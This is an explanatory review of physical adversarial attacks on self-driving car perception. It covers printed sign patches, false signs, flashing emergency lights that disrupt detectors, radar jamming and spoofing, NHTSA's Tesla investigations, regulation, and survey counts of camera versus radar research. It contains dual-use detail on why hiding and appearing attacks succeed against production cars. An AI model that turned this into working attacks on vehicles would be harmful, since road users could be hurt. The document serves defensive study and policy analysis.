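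A stored map did not help the cars, because no map would contain temporary signs on a car-park roof. The team told all four manufacturers about the results and agreed with them not to reveal exactly which models it had tested. The paper does not mention any fixes.

### Signs that the car remembers

The low success rate may be partly due to a feature the researchers call spatial memorisation, which they found in three of the four cars. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. Ordinary tracking also bridges gaps in detection, but typically for no more than about 3 seconds.

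To test the memory, the team stopped each car in front of a sign, showed it for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory on every trial, even after a one-second view and a one-minute wait, but Car 1 never did.

For a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the car has m chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability f₁ at the first chance, f₂ at the second and so on, then

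hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

These formulas assume that the chances are independent. With five chances and the same probability at each, they give:

| Success at each chance | Sign stays hidden throughout | False sign appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 59% | almost 100% |
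| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |

An attack that fools the detector half the time is nearly certain to make it detect a sign that isn't there, but is nearly useless for hiding a real one. A success rate averaged over all frames doesn't show this difference.

The number of chances depends on speed. If the car can detect a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to store it, then

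m = d/(vt)

If the detection distance is 30 metres and the storage time is one second, a car travelling at 8 km/h, as in the parking-roof tests, has about 13 chances to detect the target. A hiding attack must work at every chance, so one that works 90% of the time at each would succeed on 24% of passes. At 56 km/h the car has about two chances, and the same attack would succeed on 82% of passes. The slow test may therefore have made the cars look safer against hiding attacks than they would be in traffic. However, higher speed also increases motion blur, which could weaken the printed pattern. Only a faster test on a closed track can show which effect is larger.

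Wang and colleagues used the formulas to reassess each of the three methods on the research models its inventors had computed it for. They measured the success rate in six distance ranges from 0 to 30 metres, then averaged the results over speeds of 40 to 56 km/h and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success allowing for memory | Weakest distance range |
|---|---|---|---|
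| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% at 5 to 10 m |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 56.6% at 5 to 10 m |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% at 15 to 20 m |

The last column explains most of the drop. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but the car would already have stored the sign at 15 to 20 metres. When the team tested the patterns on six other research models, the average success rate was 39.1% per frame but fell to 12.6% when memory of stored signs was taken into account, much closer to the 6.67% on the cars.

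With a storage time of 0.05 seconds, a car travelling at 48 km/h has about 45 chances to detect the sign over 30 metres. If these chances are independent, an attack with a 99% success rate at each has only a 64% chance of hiding the sign throughout. This calculation probably exaggerates the drop, because successive frames show the same print from nearly the same angle, so the detector's errors tend to occur together. If the errors all occurred together, the chance would remain 99%. The true value lies between the two and would be easier to estimate from complete recordings of each approach than from averages.

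Memory also can't fully explain the results on the cars. All six attacks on Car 1 failed, even though it had no memory for stop signs. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from Car 2, which did have such a memory. Its detector must have missed the sign throughout each approach, since a single detection would have kept the sign on the display. Differences between the detectors therefore matter at least as much here as memory.

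By the same reasoning, some design improvements to appearing attacks may add little. SIB's nested pattern is designed to work both close up and far away. Adding it to an RP2 poster raised the average success per frame by about 22 percentage points. With memory taken into account, success rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already fooled the detector at some point in nearly every approach. A defence against false signs therefore has to reject the poster throughout the approach.

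### False signs on cars as sold

Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks on production vehicles using the signs they had made with an image generator, and their results fit this account. They used cars from two leading brands, which they did not name. They tried to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. They left out stop signs because one of the cars did not recognise them. A driver passed each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either directly ahead or to the side, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays.

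The false sign appeared on 97% of all passes. After each pass, the researchers drove away from the site and made sure that the car no longer had the sign in memory, so that one success would not carry over to the next pass and inflate the rate.

It is still unclear how much the computed pattern contributed. The team did not report testing the cars with a control, such as a poster of similar shape and colour without the computed pattern. A production system might accept some of those as signs too. If so, the posters would be no less of a problem, and an attacker would need less skill to make them.

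Showing a false speed limit on the dashboard is a smaller effect than braking for it. Whether a car acts on a sign depends on the maker and on which functions the driver has switched on. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but did not stop for any of the older attacks. The simulated car used a research driving system, so we can't tell from this result what the two production vehicles would have done.

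### Flashing emergency lights

Attackers can sometimes use flashing lights instead of a computed pattern. A series of Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles led Feldman, Shams and colleagues to study how such lights affect detectors, an effect they named EpileptiCar. Their first study used cameras from five add-on systems but none from a Tesla, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. A later version, *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), added recordings from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and from a car by an unnamed maker.

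The researchers ran video from the Tesla's production camera through four public detectors because they had no access to Tesla's own. The test therefore cannot show whether the Model 3 itself would have missed the vehicle.

Researchers filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with its roof lights off and 15 seconds with them flashing. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights flashing, the confidence rose and fell repeatedly, dropping below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, the confidence of the SSD detector was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. Light from the flashes scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image.

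To confirm that the flashing caused the fluctuation, the team filmed a car with blue emergency lights and measured them with a light sensor. The sensor showed a peak at about 1.3 flashes a second, and the detectors' confidence varied at the same frequency. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 11 metres during each cycle.

Three standard trackers did not make up for the missed detections, probably because the gaps were too long. If the confidence stays too low for half of each cycle, a camera taking 30 frames a second loses the vehicle for about 12 frames in a row, and Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six misses. A tracker that kept undetected objects longer could bridge the gap, but it would also keep false objects longer.

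The effect depended on the lights and the surroundings. With one set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN recognised the car with a confidence of 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With a red and blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. In another experiment, with a phone camera 5 metres from the car, the lowest confidence was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have reported the car in both cases, so a fall in confidence does not always cause a missed detection.

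Programs that remove lens flare helped little, and most were too slow for driving, so the team built a defence called Caracetamol. One network removes the flashes from the image. A copy of the detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, then processes the result. The original detector still processes the unaltered image, and the software combines both sets of detections.

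On videos of emergency vehicles, this raised YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.63 to 0.81. YOLOv3 then recognised every vehicle with a confidence above 0.5, compared with about half before. But the share it recognised with a confidence above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so the benefit depends on the threshold a carmaker uses. The evaluation also didn't count false detections, and a system that accepts detections from two detectors may produce more of them.

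Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist who was not involved in the research, considered it sound and compared the effect to a person being temporarily blinded by the lights, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. The American road-safety regulator told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers for the information but said its reward programme for reported flaws does not cover adversarial changes to the surroundings.

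Feldman and colleagues argue that an attacker could use such lights at a random place or when a chosen car approaches. The lights are easy to obtain, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. But the lights are conspicuous, and no test has yet shown them making a production vehicle hit something or brake. The study also does not explain why the radar in some of the crashed Teslas did not prevent the collisions.

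### Video demonstrations and missing radar tests

Some tests on current cars exist only as videos made for a general audience. In 2025 the video maker Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like the road beyond it. The car went through the wall, while a car with LiDAR stopped. The video shows that a picture could deceive that car on that day. Viewers can't work out a success rate because they don't know how many attempts it took, and a single car with one software version is weak evidence about others.

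Researchers have published far less about the radar in current cars. *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* remains the main test of a radar that a carmaker had installed and connected to its own software. The later spoofing experiments did not attack a car's original radar. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) lists another jamming study after the first experiments, but that study was a simulation.

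No newer test of a radar attack on an unmodified car seems to have appeared by late 2026, although carmakers may have run unpublished ones. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from one parked Model S, whose radar stopped detecting a cart a few metres away. This evidence doesn't show whether a current car would detect the interference, warn the driver or rely on its cameras instead.

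## Records from public roads

The broadest test of production vehicles used four cars on the roof of a parking structure. On public roads, millions of cars drive in low sun and fog every day and encounter worn paint and radar signals from other cars. Some of the resulting errors are recorded in complaints and crash reports. These records can reveal failures that researchers did not think to test for, but they are much less useful for finding the cause, because nobody controlled the conditions and the raw sensor data are rarely public.

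### Why crash records would miss an attack

If someone projects an image of a pedestrian onto the road, a car may brake hard. Once the projector is off, the driver sees an empty road and reports, at most, that the car braked for nothing. A road patch that looks like dirt could stay in place without anyone connecting it to a crash, and a radar ghost does not appear in photographs. To confirm an attack, investigators would need the raw sensor data and the object or transmitter, and they would have to repeat the drive with and without it.

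American crash records are not designed to collect evidence of attacks on perception. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. For its current Tesla investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) counts an incident only if the car hit something or contributed to another vehicle's collision, so an attack that caused only sudden braking would not count. The driver-assistance system must also have been on at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

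The public sees only part of what makers submit. NHTSA's page for the same investigation held 55 documents, nearly all of which were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also encountered redactions in federal records of newly identified deaths. Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

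Little may be known about a crash at first. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked by cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, switched on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The car's logs might show whether FSD was on, but investigators would also need the camera images to find out whether the flashing lights had disturbed the detector, as in the *PaniCar* experiments.

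Neither of the two NHTSA investigations examined below names deliberate deception as a cause, but neither set out to look for it, so they can't show whether anyone has tried. In the best-known case of interference with driverless cars, activists in San Francisco in 2023 put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis to make them stop. This didn't require deception, because the cones were real and detecting them as obstacles was correct.

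### Braking for nothing

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" when a car slows sharply on a clear road. An appearing attack could lead to the same complaint. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of this behaviour in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency had received 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900 incidents, or about one for every 27 cars.

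Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions, which is plausible given the usual distance between cars. If a car slows evenly by 15 mph (24 km/h) over two seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap between them shrinks by 6.7 metres. At 110 km/h, a driver following one second behind has a gap of about 30 metres. Most drivers also cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator.

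Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often the error occurred. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened the investigation. By 4 May it had 758, according to NHTSA's (2022) letter to Tesla. New complaints therefore rose from about 4.6 a day to 5.8 a day, even though Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in February and March. News of the investigation may have prompted drivers to report older incidents.

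NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. A fall this large suggests that software changes removed much of the error without an added sensor, although some drivers may have stopped complaining.

### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla changed the sensors in the affected cars during production, beginning a switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He added that people drive with their eyes. In 2025 he gave another reason, saying that a car is less safe when its sensors disagree, because it has to choose which one to rely on.

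Complaints of phantom braking rose after Tesla dropped radar, when they should have fallen if radar had been causing much of it. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints in the three months to early February 2022, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone.

Radar removal alone does not explain the timing of the complaints. Complaints began to rise in November 2021, several months after the first cars without radar reached customers. The growing number of such cars may explain part of the delay. But Tesla was also giving an early version of FSD to more drivers that autumn, and it issued a recall for false emergency braking in some of those cars. News coverage of the recall could have prompted complaints about other braking.

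Cars with radar also brake when nothing is in the way. In 2024 NHTSA extended an investigation of false emergency braking to about 3 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, which use a camera and radar together. The Tesla episode is therefore weak evidence about the value of radar and better evidence about the risk of quickly replacing a working perception system.

A better comparison would use the same cars before and after the change. This should be possible because, according to Jalopnik, Tesla switched off the radar in older cars through a software update. Tesla could use its logs to compare how often these cars braked wrongly per thousand kilometres with and without radar, on the same kinds of road, but it has not published such a comparison.

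In 2023 Tesla began fitting a newer radar to some Model S and Model X cars, but its driver assistance did not return to radar. In March 2026 NHTSA still described FSD as relying only on cameras to respond to the road.

### Glare, fog and dust

The second Tesla investigation concerns the opposite error, failing to detect something that is there. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. FSD has a degradation detector, software that should recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. In several, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

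The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on an improved degradation detector the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes. The company later announced a way of processing the camera's raw signal that it said eliminated the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know which cars had received it. The agency also suspects there were more crashes, because Tesla's data labels were inadequate for identifying them all consistently.

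In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a possible recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for all material behind its internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. It also asked how far each sensor can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions in full, including the one about the document. No recall had followed by late 2026.

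Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public and that its title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case, so the title proves little. Radar might have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed, but the car would not necessarily have braked, because radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects, so many of which come from signs and bridges. An earlier NHTSA investigation began with 11 crashes between 2018 and 2021 in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and nearly all Teslas on the road in those years had radar.

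The crashes show that a camera system can fail without detecting the problem, which an attacker could exploit. FSD sometimes failed to flag natural glare in time, and bright light aimed at the lens would resemble that glare. An improved degradation detector might catch both, but it would be much less likely to catch a printed patch, which leaves the image sharp and well lit. Errors with signs also occur without an attacker. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) belongs to a separate investigation of how well FSD detects and obeys signals, signs and lane markings, and a misreading caused by an attack could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

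### When cars' radars interfere

Car radars interfere with one another even without an attack. When two cars face each other, each radar receives the other's signal directly, so that signal is much stronger than an echo.

It seldom produces a ghost target, because the two radars rarely send the same chirp. Suppose one chirp rises by 30 MHz per microsecond and the other by 20. The difference between their frequencies then changes by 10 MHz every microsecond. A receiver that accepts differences of up to 15 MHz in either direction picks up the foreign chirp for

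(15 + 15) / 10 = 3 microseconds

out of a 40-microsecond chirp. This short burst contains many frequencies, so it raises the noise at all distances instead of creating an object at one. The weak echo of a pedestrian disappears in that noise before the echo of a car does. Software can recognise the burst and cut it out, which in this example costs 7.5% of the chirp.

Two radars' chirps create a ghost only if they have almost the same slope and start within about half a microsecond of each other. If identical radars repeat their chirps every 40 microseconds with unrelated timing, the chance that the chirps start close enough together is about 1 in 40. Even then, the mismatch between the radars' clocks would usually make the ghost appear to move implausibly fast, so a tracker could reject it.

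In dense traffic, a car's radar picks up signals from many other radars. The *Radar Congestion Study*, which Buller and colleagues wrote for NHTSA in 2018, modelled crowded roads and estimated that this interference could be several powers of ten stronger than the echoes a radar needs. The estimate is hard to check against crash records, because the report looks the same whether a radar missed a pedestrian because of interference or for some other reason. Interference gives manufacturers a commercial reason to vary the timing of their radar chirps, which would also make it harder for an attacker to make the radar detect a false object.

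### The case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo and Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to many carmakers, draw the opposite conclusion from Tesla's. Waymo's taxis carry LiDAR and radar as a backup for their cameras. Mobileye's design for driverless cars, which it calls "True Redundancy", has one subsystem that perceives the road with cameras alone and another that uses radar and LiDAR. Each must be able to support driving without the other, so Mobileye can test them separately. In 2024 the company stopped developing its own LiDAR, partly because bought-in units were becoming cheaper, but kept developing its own high-resolution radar.

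This design works best when the two subsystems fail for separate reasons. Manufacturers' failure rates from ordinary driving don't include attacks that make both fail at once, such as the boards that hid a car from camera, LiDAR and radar together.

More sensors also do not guarantee a correct response. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 taxis after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, even though the taxis had all three kinds of sensor. Neither company has published a test of its complete system against a deliberate attack on several sensors, so their argument is strongest for failures caused by weather, dirt and broken hardware.

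### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which the European Union, Japan and others apply to new cars, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test whether the protections work. It lists interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" as a threat, but doesn't prescribe a test with a false radar echo or an altered sign. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so it is debatable whether the definition covers a sticker that touches no component of the car.

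ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard that makers often use to meet the regulation, describes how to carry out the risk assessment. Engineers identify what needs protection, such as the radar's distance measurement, and rate how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could cause. They may reduce the risk or accept it with a justification. A maker could therefore consider radar spoofing, judge it too difficult to be likely, and comply without building a defence.

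New rules for automated driving take a similar approach. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations rely more on the maker's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe (the safety case) and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Whether anyone tests a car with a deceived sensor will therefore probably depend on the safety case and the authority that approves it. Countries can still object to the version known as Regulation 185 or decline to apply it, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

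According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's cybersecurity group planned to review the cyber requirements of that regulation in April 2026. By September, it reports, the group's work on Regulation 155 concerned vehicles built in several stages, the roles of approval authorities and separate approval of components, but not sensor deception.

On 30 July 2026, China published its first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions, and the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Digital Trends reports that it sets requirements for responding to hazards and calls for outside organisations to run confirmatory tests. It is unclear whether those tests include deliberate attempts to deceive the cars.

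The most explicit guidance is American. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity recommendations advise makers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, and jamming and spoofing of radar and LiDAR, but compliance is voluntary. A separate American rule requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles from 2029 and includes two tests for false braking, one in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and one in which it passes between two parked cars. Both tests use ordinary objects, so a car could pass them and still brake for a ghost target.

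## Surveys of the research, and why cameras receive more attention than radar

Engineers who rate the feasibility of an attack for a carmaker's risk assessment depend heavily on published research. Far more of that research covers cameras than radar, but surveys differ on how much more.

### Four counts of the literature

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies. Their main table has 17 rows on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on fused perception. If each fusion study counts towards every sensor attacked in it, the totals rise to 21 for cameras, 22 for LiDAR and 8 for radar. By this count, researchers have studied radar much less than cameras, but they have studied LiDAR about as much as cameras.

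Cameras receive clearly more attention than radar in three other surveys. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, by Shen and colleagues, analyses 53 papers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cover 121 papers on attacks and defences involving cars, ground robots and drones. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, reviews 51 papers on physical attacks.

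| Survey | Years covered | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Zhang, Luo and colleagues | 2015 to 2025 | about 30 | 18 to 20 | 5 |
| Chi and colleagues | 2020 to 2024 | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues | mainly 2017 to 2021 | 60.0% | 21.5% | 1 attack |

The figures for Zhang, Luo and colleagues are counts of the papers in their table of attacks. Chi and colleagues' 37 camera papers include two on thermal cameras. The table leaves out attacks on fused perception.

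### How the search changes the balance

The surveys disagree partly because they used different search terms. Khan and colleagues searched for each sensor by name, using "camera spoofing", "LiDAR spoofing" and "radar spoofing" alongside broader terms. The word "spoofing" also fits a false radio signal better than a sticker. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list "computer vision" and "LiDAR" among their search terms, but not radar, and they removed papers unrelated to vision. Of the 237 papers they kept, 158 concern computer vision in general. Their collection is useful for studying camera attacks, but it can't be used to judge how rare radar attacks are. Gupta and Passerone count radar as part of a car's vision system, but their review of attacks on detection and sign recognition includes no radar examples.

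The years a survey covers also affect which attacks it includes. Shen and colleagues' main search ended in 2021, before MetaWave, TileMask and MadRadar were published. Khan and colleagues started with papers from 2019, which excludes the stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 and the 2016 jamming of a Tesla's radar. A later start removes more camera work than radar work because camera attacks became popular earlier.

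Radio researchers often publish at conferences on mobile computing and networking. Khan and colleagues searched these conferences, as did Zhang, Luo and colleagues, but the systematic part of Shen and colleagues' search covered security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics. Chi and colleagues list only one radar attack. Their choice of conferences does not explain this, because they name as sources the security conferences where MetaWave, TileMask, mmSpoof and MadRadar appeared in 2023 or 2024. They were looking for attacks that work without knowledge of the target system, which might exclude some of the four but not MadRadar. Adding all four would raise their radar count from one to five.

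Cameras have received more attention than radar in every survey, by a factor of 2.4 to 37, and correcting the omissions would not reverse the order. Their lead over LiDAR is less certain, ranging from none in Khan and colleagues' table to about four to one in Chi and colleagues'. The surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they cover some of the same work, such as the radar attack by Sun and colleagues, which all four include.

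### LiDAR as a test of the explanations

There are many more studies of LiDAR than of radar, although neither sensor can detect the colour of a traffic light and sending false signals to either takes special equipment. A good explanation for the small number of radar studies should account for this difference.

The camera's ability to read signs, lights and lane markings accounts for much of its lead over LiDAR in the number of studies. These tasks make up 23 of the 37 camera studies in Chi and colleagues' table. Without them, cameras would lead LiDAR by 14 to 9 but would still lead radar by 14 to 1. In Khan and colleagues' table, the same tasks make up at least 7 of the 17 camera studies, leaving at most 10, compared with 7 for radar. How much these tasks explain the gap between cameras and radar therefore depends on which survey better represents the research.

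Printing a pattern is also cheap. Chi and colleagues class an attack as low-cost if its equipment costs less than 100 dollars and as high-cost if it costs more than 1,000 dollars. Patches fall into the first group and radio attacks on radar into the second. Cost helps explain why patches are popular, but it doesn't explain why LiDAR has attracted many more studies than radar, because Chi and colleagues also describe imitating a LiDAR's signal as expensive.

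The availability of public data fits the pattern better. In Khan and colleagues' table, nearly all the camera studies list a public image dataset, and 16 of the 17 LiDAR studies list KITTI, nuScenes or SemanticKITTI. Five of the seven radar studies list no dataset. Of the other two, Hadad and colleagues' study used data they recorded themselves, and the other lists SemanticKITTI, which consists of LiDAR scans. A student with a laptop can download a LiDAR detector and thousands of scans for testing attacks on it, but would have trouble doing the same for radar.

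Public radar data include the RADIATE collection, recorded in bad weather, and the radar points in nuScenes. The nuScenes points have already passed through the radar's signal processing, so researchers can't use them to test how a false chirp would affect that processing. The shortage of raw signals is a plausible obstacle to research on learned radar models, but less of one to spoofing experiments, which produce their own measurements.

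Computer vision supplied methods as well as data. Half of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed change the surface colours or patterns of an object, which they attribute to how directly researchers can adapt earlier attacks on digital images. More than half of the papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences also had public code, compared with 7 of 34 from security conferences. Only 1 of the 12 attacks that send signals at a sensor or tamper with it had public code, partly because such attacks usually involve hardware designs. Researchers may therefore have to rebuild a radar attack before they can improve it, whereas they can often start from working software when improving a patch.

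### Radio equipment, permission and closed software

Building a radar attack requires radio equipment, such as the programmable radios Komissarov and Wool used, and skills that few machine-learning groups have. Khan and colleagues point out that most research groups specialise in only one or two of the fields involved, such as signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering.

These obstacles may have delayed radar research. In 2022, Ordean and Garcia described their attacks as the first truly wireless ones, to their knowledge, on automotive-grade radar at 76 to 78 GHz. By then, researchers had been publishing physical attacks on stop signs for about five years. Yan and colleagues had already jammed a Tesla's radar through the air in 2016, so Ordean and Garcia's description fits controlled spoofing better than jamming.

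Legal limits on transmitting may discourage some experiments. US federal law, for example, forbids deliberate interference with authorised radio signals. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing in a shielded room or through a cable, but the test is then less like real driving. It is unclear how many studies these limits have prevented. Khan and colleagues list causes for the gaps in the field, including expensive equipment and safety requirements, but do not mention radio licences.

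Closed software does not fully explain why radar receives less attention, because carmakers keep their camera software secret too. Researchers can study camera attacks using a public detector such as YOLO in place of a carmaker's own. For radar, they can buy a development kit, but its detection and filtering may differ from those in a production car, and it costs money, while YOLO is free to download.

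Carmakers' growing reliance on vision probably explains little of the greater attention to cameras. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite Tesla's omission of radar and LiDAR as a leading example of this trend. But Tesla began removing radar only in 2021, and Shen and colleagues' survey, which mostly covers papers up to that year, already contains far more attacks on cameras than on radar. If research followed the sensors in ordinary cars, radar should also have attracted more studies than LiDAR, which far fewer cars carry.

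The best-supported explanation is the availability of ready-made models and data, because both cameras and LiDAR have more of these than radar does. This availability may also be partly a result of the imbalance in research, since people collect and share data for problems that already have many researchers. The counts do not show how much each affects the other.

### What counts as white-box knowledge

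Khan and colleagues offer another reason for the popularity of camera attacks. They write that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar rely on white-box assumptions. MadRadar is an exception, because it estimates an unknown radar's settings from its signal. Khan and colleagues' own table lists seven radar studies and marks three of them, including MadRadar, as something other than white-box. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also cite both white-box and black-box radar spoofing, and *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* classifies jamming as typically black-box, because a jammer doesn't need the radar's internal settings.

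The term also covers very different amounts of knowledge. Sun and colleagues' attacker knows the radar's settings but doesn't need to know anything about the perception software. A white-box attack on a camera model usually requires the network's weights, which are much harder for an outsider to obtain.

The surveys classify Sun and colleagues' attack differently. Khan and colleagues call it white-box, as do Zhang, Luo and colleagues. Shen and colleagues call it grey-box, and Chi and colleagues list its test car as a black-box victim. Comparing the share of white-box attacks on each sensor is therefore a poor way to judge which sensor is easier to attack from outside.

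Camera researchers often make the same assumption. Shen and colleagues found that 66.7% of the attacks in their mostly camera-based collection were white-box, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box. Camera attacks can be easier to transfer to an unknown system, but most of the research has not depended on such transfer.

### What the studies test and what they recommend

Of the 48 studies reviewed by Khan and colleagues, 41 alter the sensor's input, for example with a patch or a false signal. Seven attack later processing and six attack the fusion step, with some studies in more than one group. Altering the input is a reasonable choice for attackers who can reach the road but not the car's computer. However, Khan and colleagues found no study of an attack that gradually degrades perception, such as malicious software that shifts a LiDAR's calibration a little each week. A check designed to detect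 sudden changes might miss such an attack.

Khan and colleagues write that only 15 papers include real-world testing, although their table lists real-world conditions for at least 19. The difference may depend on whether an outdoor recording counts as a test. The table lists real-world conditions for six of the seven radar studies, all except the cable experiment by Komissarov and Wool. So although radar research is scarce, much of it involves physical measurements. Radar researchers have less choice about this than camera researchers, because there are few public radar recordings on which to compute an attack.

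Tests of the whole car are even rarer. Shen and colleagues say a suitable research vehicle costs about $250,000, not including a test site. They found system-level tests in only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection, the most heavily studied part of the driving system. The number of camera papers can therefore be a misleading measure of how much researchers know about the danger to a moving car.

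Researchers have studied defences less than attacks. In Shen and colleagues' survey, attacks make up 85.7% of the contributions and effective defences 14.3%, whereas the drone security survey they use for comparison is almost evenly split. Only three of the eight papers with defences report tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Many researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor recommend adding another. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of 48 papers propose fusion as a defence, and criticise such papers for often giving no evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also criticise the shortage of fusion tests, but cite benchmarks in which fusion made systems more robust against attacks on one sensor. Both positions can hold, because fusion can help on average and still fail against a particular attack.

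Researchers who recommend adding a second sensor could test that recommendation by running their attack on the same system with and without it. If the camera alone misses a car in 90% of trials and the fused system misses it in 85%, the second sensor has helped little, even if fusion improves the average score on ordinary roads. They should then recompute the attack using knowledge of the fusion method.

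### Research attention and risk

The number of published attacks on a sensor does not measure the danger from them. A simple estimate of risk over a year would be

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt causes harm × average harm

A printed pattern tried 1,000 times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash each time, would cause one crash on average. So would a radar attack tried only 10 times with a 1 in 10 chance. Nobody has reliable figures for how often either attack would be tried on public roads or how often it would cause a crash, and the literature contains little that would help estimate them. Chi and colleagues note that it lacks risk analysis and argue that an attack's success rate cannot express its physical consequences.

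Cameras may be over-represented because attacks on them are easier to produce and publish. A researcher can compute a patch for a public detector and report a large drop in its score without testing a car. Such a paper adds to the count of camera papers even if the patch would fail against a carmaker's software. Production vehicles resisted most of the sticker attacks researchers tried on them, which suggests that the count exaggerates at least this part of the risk.

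There are also reasons beyond convenience to focus on cameras. A camera error can make a vehicle misread a sign, which radar cannot correct, and many more people can put up a printed image than build a transmitter. Tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest that fused models may also depend mainly on the camera. These are good reasons to study cameras more than radar, but they don't justify any particular ratio of camera to radar research.

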